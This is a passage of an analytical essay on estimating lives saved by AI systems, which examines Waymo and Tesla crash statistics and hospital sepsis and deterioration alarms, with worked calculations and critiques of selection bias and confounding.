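Waymo now does better than human drivers in every row, including the one with mismatched units. Against the local baseline, its cars have been in about 67% fewer fatal crashes than people would have been, a difference of four crashes. The 95% range is still wide, from 96% fewer to 21% more. A fleet no safer than local drivers would have done this well about 6% of the time.

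The evidence is therefore close to the usual threshold. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would pass Kalra and Paddock's one-sided test against the local baseline at about 286 million miles, a few weeks of driving beyond the June total. Koopman, however, estimates that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles.

The threshold of 286 million miles may be too low. The local baseline includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, according to Kalra and Paddock. If leaving out motorcycles and trucks lowered the baseline by a fifth, the threshold would rise to about 357 million miles. Repeating the test every quarter also raises the chance of passing by luck. Waymo says it will report fatal crashes separately once power analyses done in advance show that a difference could be detectable, which should limit this problem if it keeps to the plan.

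One more death could also move the threshold. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a fatal crash in Dallas on the night of 7 August. The crash does not belong in the table, because it happened after June and Dallas is outside the five areas. Adding it would also require adding the miles Waymo's cars have driven in Dallas and the miles they have driven everywhere else since June.

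### Serious injuries as a substitute for deaths

Because deaths are so few, Waymo counts them together with serious injuries in a category called "serious injury or worse". Zipper complains that data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing. But Waymo's reason for pooling is sound. If a system turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would fall and make the system look safer.

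Pooling avoids that error but cannot show how many deaths the system prevents. On Waymo's streets, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes in the pooled category, about 6 of them fatal. A large drop in nonfatal crashes would therefore sharply reduce the pooled total even if fatal crashes did not fall.

For deaths to fall by the same percentage as serious crashes, a serious crash must be as likely to kill under the system as under people. In general:

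relative risk of death = relative risk of a serious crash × (fatal share of the system's serious crashes ÷ fatal share of people's)

Waymo's relative risk of serious crashes is about 0.05, a reduction of about 95%. If its three serious crashes include both of its fatal ones, as its counting rules imply, then 67% of its serious crashes were fatal, compared with about 10% for human drivers. Its relative risk of death is then about 0.05 × 67/10, or 0.33. This is the same 67% reduction as before, well short of the 95% for serious crashes.

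Three crashes are a very small sample, and the two human figures come from slightly different areas. Still, if Waymo's serious crashes were no deadlier than human drivers', the chance of two or more of the three being fatal would be only about 3%. That is a reason not to quote the 95% figure as though it applied to deaths.

The share of crashes that are fatal could rise or fall. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and have no driver who could be drunk, which should prevent many of the deadliest crashes. The remaining crashes are mostly caused by other drivers. In 48 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Such crashes are usually mild, but a stopped car can't avoid a driver who approaches at high speed.

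Henry Liu suggested to Zipper that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier because passengers are less likely to wear seat belts. Waymo requires seat belts, but Teoh and colleagues found at least one unbelted person in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in their crash sample.

The Argument defends the substitution by noting that researchers routinely use a common outcome when the one they care about is rare. It concedes that the deaths alone prove little, but holds that large falls in injuries, airbag deployments and pedestrian crashes are enough to bet on fewer deaths. That seems right. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they could match the human death rate only if each of their injury crashes were 5.6 times as likely to kill. The injury record therefore makes a reduction in deaths likely, but it doesn't establish the size of the reduction, which a national estimate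 requires.

### From five areas to the whole country

The hope that driverless cars could nearly end road deaths is older than any robotaxi service. Zipper traces it to a talk about 16 years ago by Sebastian Thrun, an early leader of the field, who raised the possibility of reducing or even eliminating fatal crashes. Waymo's results seem to show how large the reduction could be. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, report 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024, over 3.3 trillion miles. If deaths fell by 95% across all cars, about 37,400 fewer people would die each year.

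This calculation applies a result from city streets in five warm areas to every road in the country. The table below counts a reduction only where Waymo has a driving record, then replaces the 95% with a figure based on the evidence on deaths. The shares for roads, weather and adoption are assumed round numbers, which readers can replace with their own.

| Step | Assumption | Lives saved a year |
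|---|---|---|
| Every car on every road | 95% fewer deaths | 37,400 |
| Leave out rural roads and freeways | 40% of deaths are on rural roads and 10% on urban freeways | 18,700 |
| Leave out snow and ice | 5% of the remaining deaths | 17,800 |
| Partial adoption | driverless cars do a quarter of the remaining driving | 4,400 |
| Use Waymo's record on deaths | 67% fewer instead of 95% | 3,100 |
| Allow for chance in that record | from 96% fewer to 21% more | from 4,500 saved to 1,000 lost |

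Giving no credit for rural roads and freeways is harsh. Many rural deaths involve a single car leaving the road, and Waymo's cars have had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 72. Kalra and Paddock also note that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, and alcohol doesn't impair an autonomous system on any kind of road.

But higher speeds make mistakes more dangerous, and some mistakes are specific to freeways. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so under the company's rules the crash would not count against it even if someone had died.

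Snow matters less to the total, but Waymo has almost no evidence about driving in it, because none of its five areas gets much snow. Crash rates are hard to predict even for a new city with similar weather. When Jang used standard starting assumptions to forecast crash rates for cities where Waymo had no record, the ranges spanned several orders of magnitude, and Jang needed tighter assumptions to get usable ranges.

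Partial adoption cuts the estimate by three-quarters, while leaving out rural roads and freeways cuts it by half. Even a quarter of driving is a long way off, since 4 million driverless miles a week is about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. But scaling deaths in proportion to miles is a little pessimistic while driverless cars are rare, because a driverless car that avoids a collision with a human driver also protects the people in the other vehicle. The Argument's figures imply about 1.4 vehicles in fatal crashes for every death, so the number of lives saved early on could be around 40% higher than in the table. The table also assumes that people travel no more than they do now, but Zipper expects driverless cars to increase driving, and quotes Koopman in favour of counting deaths per person instead of per mile.

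Driverless cars might still save tens of thousands of lives a year. If every car in the country were driverless and matched Waymo's record on deaths on every road and in all weather, the estimate would be about 26,000 lives saved a year. Allowing only for chance, the range runs from 38,000 lives saved to 8,000 more deaths.

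## Which miles are counted in driver-assistance statistics

Unlike a Waymo car, a car with driver assistance has a driver who can take over when the road gets difficult, and who therefore decides which miles the software drives. Tesla makes the best-known safety claims for such systems. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches. Tesla reports that cars using FSD travel about seven times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. That ratio depends on when drivers choose to use FSD as well as on the software.

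### How drivers' choices create a safety benefit

In the invented figures below, assistance makes no difference to safety on either kind of road. Drivers simply use it mostly on freeways.

| | Assisted miles (millions) | Assisted crashes | Manual miles (millions) | Manual crashes | Crashes per million miles, assisted or manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 90 | 18 | 30 | 6 | 0.2 |
| City streets | 10 | 8 | 70 | 56 | 0.8 |
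| Total | 100 | 26 | 100 | 62 | |

Assisted driving has 58% fewer crashes per mile overall. Even if assistance doubled the crash rate on both kinds of road, assisted driving would still look safer, with 52 crashes compared with 62 for unassisted driving.

Comparing freeways only with freeways removes this effect, but drivers also choose where to use assistance within each kind of road. Suppose that nine-tenths of freeway miles have 0.1 crashes per million miles, and the last tenth, around merges and exits, has 1.1. The average is 0.2. If drivers switch assistance off before every merge and exit, the crash rate with assistance on will be 0.1, half the rate for people who drive the whole freeway by hand.

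Tesla counts a crash against its driver-assistance system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, but not those where the driver took control half a minute before a difficult exit and crashed there.

### The Autosteer audit

In January 2017 NHTSA published a comparison that avoided this problem. The agency had opened an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's earlier assistance package, after a fatal crash in Florida, and it published the comparison when it closed the investigation. It compared crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, and included all miles whether or not the driver was using Autosteer. NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags went off had fallen by almost 40%, but gave no counts.

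Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data. NHTSA refused, saying that releasing them would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The company sued, and the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company published the resulting audit, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in 2019.

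NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The rate fell from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles, or 39%. But many of the earlier miles were missing:

| Mileage records | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
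| Gap around the installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| None before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Treated as sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

Another 135 cars had other faults in their records. For the cars in the third row, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer was installed but none of the miles driven before then, which made the earlier crash rate too high. It counted earlier mileage for only about half of the 28,904 cars that had been driven before installation.

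For the vehicles in the second row, the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it were often far apart, and NHTSA left out the roughly 59 million miles driven in between. This group's crash rate fell by 77% if all those miles came after installation, and rose by about 60% if they all came before.

In the first row, the only one with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is poor evidence that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. With 32 crashes before Autosteer and 64 after, the uncertainty from chance alone ranges from a 4% rise to one of more than 140%. The data also exclude cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer, so the earlier rate may be too low. Quality Control Systems did not vouch for the data either, and its conclusion that they could not support NHTSA's claim seems right.

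The audit also cites an insurance study in which cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. The audit suggests that a comparison with cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot would better answer NHTSA's question.

By May 2018 NHTSA was already calling its own analysis "cursory". When the audit appeared, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing the report "with interest". Tesla did not publicly object to the release of the data. The Drive reported that Tesla had repeatedly used the 40% figure to defend itself.

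### Adjusting Autopilot's record for road type and age

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for miles per crash with Autopilot on and with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot on was on average 43% lower than with only active safety features. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), the civil engineer Noah Goodall tested how much of this difference came from the roads where drivers used Autopilot. Tesla did not publish mileage by road type, so Goodall needed two further numbers.

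The first came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. The second came from a national study that recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars. These drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

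If r is the crash rate on freeways, each mix of roads gives an average rate of:

Autopilot's roads: 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 1.07r

Manual drivers' roads: 0.30r + 0.70 × 2.01r = 1.71r

So an Autopilot with no effect on safety would still have shown a 37% lower crash rate. After the adjustment, the average reduction shrank from 43% to 10%. Quarterly results ranged from 32% fewer crashes in early 2020 to 9% more in late 2019.

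Tesla owners are concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, so Goodall also adjusted the crash rates to match the age mix of all American drivers, which raised them by about 11%. The adjustment raised the Autopilot and manual rates together, so it matters only for comparisons with the general public. Goodall could not make those comparisons directly because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

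The 10% figure is rough. The road shares come from a few cars, mostly around Boston in early 2018, and the calculation assumes that Tesla drivers face the same difference between road types as everyone else. It also can't correct for bad weather or for drivers who take over before changing lanes, which Goodall mentions as further reasons Autopilot's miles might be easier.

### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

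Tesla has changed how it reports crash rates several times. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories, with and without Autopilot. In November 2025 Tesla published separate figures for FSD, which The Verge reported as about 5.1 million miles per major collision. Tesla's benchmark for the average American driver was about 0.7 million. A later update, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, gave 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

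Tesla's later claims have been larger than sevenfold, though they have not risen steadily. In June 2026 US senators asked for proof of Tesla's claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). By November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

The American benchmark is a poor match for Tesla's own figures. Tesla counts one of its cars as having a "major" collision when that car's airbags or similar one-use restraints go off. For the national figure, it counts every vehicle in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A crash between two cars in which one needs towing and no restraint goes off therefore adds two vehicles to the benchmark but would add none to Tesla's count. Crashes that go unreported lower the benchmark. The benchmark also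 includes much older cars, and its split between highways and other roads comes from Teslas driven manually, so the split provides no separate evidence about American highways.

Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismissed the November 2025 figures as so full of holes that "we can conclude nothing useful". More detailed data have since become available. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for regulatory approval in Europe, lists collisions and miles by road type for January to October 2025. Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million North American miles, or 0.20 per million. The reduction depends on the comparison:

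| Compared with | Major collisions per million miles | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's US average | 1.43 | 86% |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 0.51 | 61% |
| The same Teslas, weighted to match FSD's roads | 0.39 | 49% |

Unlike in the invented example, a benefit remains on every type of road, from 40% on local streets to 69% on arterial roads. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that these may affect when people turn FSD on. On the invented freeway, where drivers took over for the most dangerous tenth of the miles, selection alone produced a 50% reduction. Real drivers are unlikely to avoid the worst miles so consistently, so I suspect some of the 49% is real, though nobody can tell from these data how much.

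The lane-change figures show how takeovers could affect the comparison. On highways, Tesla counts 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% reduction, compared with 52% for highway driving as a whole. Software that waits for a gap may well change lanes more safely. But if a driver takes over to force their way into a crowded exit lane, that lane change counts as manual.

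A change in where a system is driven can also make it look worse over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentary hostile to Tesla, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same. The shift cannot explain the 160% rise in airbag crashes on highways, which is hard to judge without knowing how much highway mileage grew.

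### Deaths and redacted records

None of these figures is a death rate. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 30 mph loses only about 1 mph from the impact itself. Tesla's threshold for a minor collision is a change in speed of about 5 mph, so a collision that killed a pedestrian might count as neither major nor minor unless a restraint deployed. This affects FSD and manual driving alike, but it means the collision figures could miss many of the deaths that a lives-saved claim is about.

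Federal crash reports provide only some of the missing information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe an investigation that found three more deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as on, and they question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Journalists have tried to identify such crashes themselves, as in Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026).

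### Who gets the credit when the driver intervenes

When a driver takes over from FSD and avoids a crash, the miles up to that point count as crash-free FSD miles. The collision rate therefore measures the software and the supervising driver together. Tesla says much the same, and argues that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent a system designed for use with an attentive driver.

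Tesla's collision rate for FSD reflects both the software's driving and the driver's interventions, so it is a fair basis for asking whether people should drive with FSD or without it, but a misleading one for asking whether the software drives better than people. Suppose the software alone would have a major collision every 100,000 miles, and drivers prevented 98% of them. Together they would have one every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's reported figure. Yet without the driver, the software would have major collisions seven times as often as the average American driver, by Tesla's estimate. The combined collision rate alone can't distinguish this software from software that needed no help.

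To separate the two, Tesla would have to replay a sample of takeovers and estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver had not intervened. Tesla reports that drivers now take over less often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many crashes drivers prevent, because many takeovers prevent nothing and a driver who has come to trust the system may fail to take over when necessary.

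Robotaxis operate without a supervisor in the car, so the billions of supervised miles are weak evidence of their safety. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety employee in the passenger seat (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). By July 2026 it was reporting over 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). A fleet that only matched Tesla's American benchmark would have a 58% chance of driving that distance without a major collision.

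*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of service for Tesla's Cybercab, a newer robotaxi. We can't calculate a crash rate from the eight crashes without knowing how many miles the cars drove. If all eight were serious enough to report to the police, the cars would need to have driven about 2 million miles to match the crash rate for human drivers in the Insurance Institute's study of Waymo.

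## Medical AI: from an early warning to a life saved

A hospital alarm, like a supervised car, works through a person. The software can't give antibiotics or move anyone to intensive care, so it saves a life only if five things happen in turn:

1. The system flags a patient who is getting worse.
2. The flag arrives before the staff already know.
3. Someone acts on it.
4. The action works, and works better because it came sooner.
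5. The patient would otherwise have died.

Most of the studies concern either general deterioration on hospital wards or sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

### From 2,552 patients to about one life

Many American hospitals keep their medical records in software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) and flagged the other 843, but staff gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the flagged cases, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

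Getting from 183 patients to a number of lives takes three assumptions:

- Under usual care, 10% of the patients die. In a later study at the same hospital, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, recorded a 30-day death rate of 9.9% for sepsis.
- Staff act on 55% of the flags. In San Diego, nurses answered about that share of sepsis alerts by promising to tell a doctor at once, according to Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.
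- Treatment starts three hours sooner, and each hour of delay raises the risk of death by 4%. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite that figure from earlier research.

| | Patients | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 2,552 | 255 |
| Flagged by the model | 843 | 84 |
| Flagged and not treated in time | 183 | 18 |
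| Staff act on the flag | 101 | 10 |
| Lives saved by treating them three hours sooner | | about 1 |

If staff acted on every flag and earlier treatment worked twice as well, the estimate would be about four lives saved. It could be higher if the patients staff treat late are sicker than average. But a developer who multiplied the 255 deaths by the share of cases flagged would claim 84.

The alarm also creates a lot of work. In the Michigan data, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one who had sepsis and was not getting timely antibiotics.

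### What a flag in old records shows

Developers often report that their software would have flagged patients hours before doctors made the diagnosis. They run the software on the records of past patients, when nobody received its flags, and measure the time between the first flag and the diagnosis. This can show that the system would have raised an alarm, but not whether a nurse was already worried, whether anyone would have responded, or whether an earlier response would have changed the outcome.

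An early warning can be less impressive than it looks, because hospital records reflect what the staff already suspected. A doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders a blood culture or a lactate test. If the software uses that order, or the antibiotics that follow, as input, it may be predicting a diagnosis that the doctor has already begun to make.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives figures for this effect in Epic's model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when it could use data from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Percentages like these usually measure how often a model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, in which case 53% is barely better than the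 50% expected from guessing.

The Michigan researchers got 63% on the same scale, well below what Epic had reported. One of them nonetheless said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic had relied on billing codes. Hospitals add billing codes to describe care they have already given, so the codes are a poor guide to when a warning would have been useful.

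Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits. It scored 82% to 92% on the same scale, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, nearly twice the old share. Its correct flags came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site.

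This is a real improvement in the flag and its timing. But the count of sepsis cases includes only patients for whom someone eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. It omits patients whose sepsis everyone missed, the ones an alarm could help most. The researchers also excluded sepsis that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable then. This removed 30% of cases at Michigan.

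They did not study deaths. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and hid the scores from staff so that the model could not influence treatment. The model scored 89% overall, and 75% when they counted only the scores from before the first lactate order. Cutting off the data at the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. So the new version still depends somewhat on clinicians' suspicions, but much less than the old one did.

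Models for general deterioration have similar limits. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how Stanford Hospital chose the threshold for an alarm meant to give 6 to 18 hours' notice. At the best setting, one in five alarms was correct, and the alarm identified one in five of the patients who went on to need urgent care (20% precision and 20% recall).

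### TREWS and the speed of the response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University, did much better at getting staff to respond. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it generated 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and that staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. At one health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Part of the difference is that clinicians helped design TREWS. At their suggestion, the developers made one version wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, which reduced false alarms but also gave staff somewhat less warning.

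The evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Significantly fewer patients died in the first group.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS. A hospital deciding whether to install it also needs to know how quickly its doctors would have recognised the same patients without it.

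Doctors also don't choose at random which alerts to confirm quickly. In the invented example below, the alarm has no effect on whether patients survive. One in ten patients with typical sepsis dies, compared with one in four patients with a puzzling illness that might not be sepsis. Doctors quickly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the puzzling ones.

| | Confirmed quickly | Deaths | Confirmed late or never | Deaths |
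|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 typical cases | 560 | 56 | 140 | 14 |
| 300 puzzling cases | 120 | 30 | 180 | 45 |
| Total | 680 | 86 (12.6%) | 320 | 59 (18.4%) |

Quick confirmation appears to cut deaths by 31%, although it has no effect. How puzzling the case is affects both the doctor's response and the patient's chance of dying, a problem known as confounding. Researchers can adjust for age, vital signs and other illnesses, but what makes a case puzzling to the doctor is often missing from the record. Staffing could bias the result in the same way if overstretched wards are both slower to confirm alerts and worse at treating patients. If doctors instead rush to the patients who look closest to death, quick confirmation will seem less useful than it is.

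The same problem affects one explanation for the San Diego results. Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with a given medical history would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse answered the alert by promising to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse saw no sign of infection. But nurses presumably called the doctor about patients who looked infected, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

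### Before and after COMPOSER and CHARTwatch

Comparing all patients before and after a hospital switches on an alarm avoids this problem, because patients are not grouped by how anyone responded to the alarm. Its weakness is that other things also change over time.

The San Diego system, COMPOSER, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 sepsis patients from the following five months with 5,065 from the previous two years. They report that the alarm reduced the share of patients who died in hospital by 1.9 percentage points, which means 22 more survivors.

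The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 points, or about 9 patients. The other 13 survivors come from a forecast by a statistical model, which the researchers fitted to the earlier months, adjusting for the season and how ill the patients were. It predicted that 11.4% of patients would have died in the later period without the alarm. Using a forecast is reasonable in principle, since the later period was mostly winter. But the forecast's 95% range was 9.8% to 13.0%, and the lower end is only just above the actual rate. The two groups of patients also had the same median scores for chronic illness and organ failure.

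Another check is whether treatment changed enough to save 22 lives. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%, which is about 21 extra patients if the figure applies to all 1,152. Quicker antibiotics for those 21 could not plausibly have saved 22 lives. The share who received the whole recommended set of tests and treatments rose by 5 points, or about 58 patients. To account for all 22 lives, better care would have had to prevent death in more than a third of those 58, when only about one in ten patients with sepsis was dying in the first place. Some patients may have had antibiotics sooner within the time limit, which these figures would not show. Still, the changes in treatment are easier to reconcile with 9 or fewer lives saved than with 22.

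The fall in deaths was statistically significant at one of the two emergency departments. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments used the alarm.

CHARTwatch, an alarm for general deterioration at a Toronto hospital, checks patients on the general medicine wards every hour. According to *From compute to care*, it pages the doctors' and charge nurse's phones about high-risk patients and emails the charge nurses a list twice a day. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises the evaluation, which covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and, for comparison, 8,470 admissions to specialist units that had no alerts.

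Researchers can use the specialist units, which did not have the alarm, to subtract changes that affected the whole hospital. Suppose that the death rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6% on the wards with the alarm and from 2.0% to 1.8% on the units without it. A simple before-and-after study would attribute the full fall of 0.4 percentage points to the alarm, but subtracting the fall on the other units leaves only 0.2. In the real study, published in 2024, deaths on the general medicine wards fell after the launch, but once the researchers had allowed for the change in the specialist units, the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

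### Kaiser Permanente's 520 deaths a year

The most striking number in this field comes from Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates every hour how likely each ward patient is to die or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, the alert goes to a nurse in a remote office, who reads the record and, if necessary, contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Kaiser pays these nurses to make sure that somebody acts on the alerts, and the rapid-response nurse has no other patients to look after.

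Kaiser switched the system on at 19 hospitals in turn between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the system was on with 28,462 in which a patient reached it while the system was off. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Kaiser Permanente (2020) gave the public the two unadjusted percentages, which differ by 23% in relative terms.

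A staggered rollout is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because in any month some hospitals have the alarm and others don't. But only the first three hospitals started in a random order. Kaiser scheduled the other 16 to suit geography and its installation teams. Deaths after an alert fell at all 19, but either an effective alarm or a general improvement in care could have caused that.

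Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible admissions, or 520 a year, with a range from 209 to 831. The rate and the annual total don't quite match. At 3.0 per 1,000, the 153,000 eligible admissions a year give about 460 deaths prevented. A total of 520 would require about 173,000 admissions, which is close to Kaiser's total including ineligible patients who went straight to intensive care. The relative risk gives a still lower estimate. A 16% cut from 20.4% is 3.3 percentage points, which over about 12,300 alerts a year is roughly 400 deaths prevented. All three estimates lie well inside the published range, so it is better to quote the range.

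The figure of 520 lives a year is also a projection that assumes every hospital has the system. Escobar and colleagues estimated that mortality fell by 3.8 percentage points among patients who reached the alert threshold. Across the 15,487 hospital stays with a live alert, that is about 590 lives saved over two and a half years.

For every 100 patients with a live alert, about 84 survived, 80 of whom would have survived anyway. Doctors and nurses cannot tell which 4 of the survivors would have died without the alert. If Kaiser had credited the alerts with every survivor, it would have claimed to have saved about 13,000 lives.

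Some of the follow-up evidence is encouraging. Patients with a live alert went to intensive care less often, left hospital sooner and were still more likely to be alive months later, so the system did more than postpone deaths past the 30-day limit. Outcomes were no worse for patients who never triggered an alert.

Nobody has explained how the system worked. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in what staff did after an alert, such as taking vital signs more often or giving different treatments, and found no consistent difference. They therefore could not rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture had saved the patients. Training staff at 19 hospitals to respond to deterioration might reduce deaths even if the computer flagged people at random, and this study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the computer's predictions.

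### Trials that measured deaths

Randomisation removes most of these doubts, because chance decides who gets the alarm. But few medical AI models reach a randomised trial, and fewer still show a meaningful benefit in one, according to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*. A trial must also be large to detect a difference in deaths. It needs about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 4.3% to 3.6%.

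A Taiwanese trial of 15,965 patients, published by Lin and others in 2024, found a fall in deaths when software warned doctors about high-risk patients. The software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. This was the only randomised trial in the review with a mortality benefit as its main result. Assuming the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 13 lives saved per 1,000 patients. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk recordings, whose death rate was 31% lower, which is the pattern we would expect if the warnings caused the benefit.

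*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports a cardiac death rate in high-risk patients of 0.2% with the alert and 2.4% without it. This fall of more than 90% is far larger than most heart treatments achieve and is probably partly due to chance. The review also reports that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

In another trial, the software's alerts did not lead to more follow-up scans. This software also read electrocardiograms, but it looked for patients whose hearts were pumping weakly, so that doctors could confirm the problem with an ultrasound scan. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports that 17.1% of patients in the alert group had the scan, compared with 17.3% in the control group. Death rates were also similar,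 at 4.3% and 4.5%. The 95% interval for the risk of death ran from 16% lower to 17% higher, so the trial doesn't exclude a benefit as large as Kaiser's. But it is hard to see how the software could have saved anyone if doctors did nothing different.

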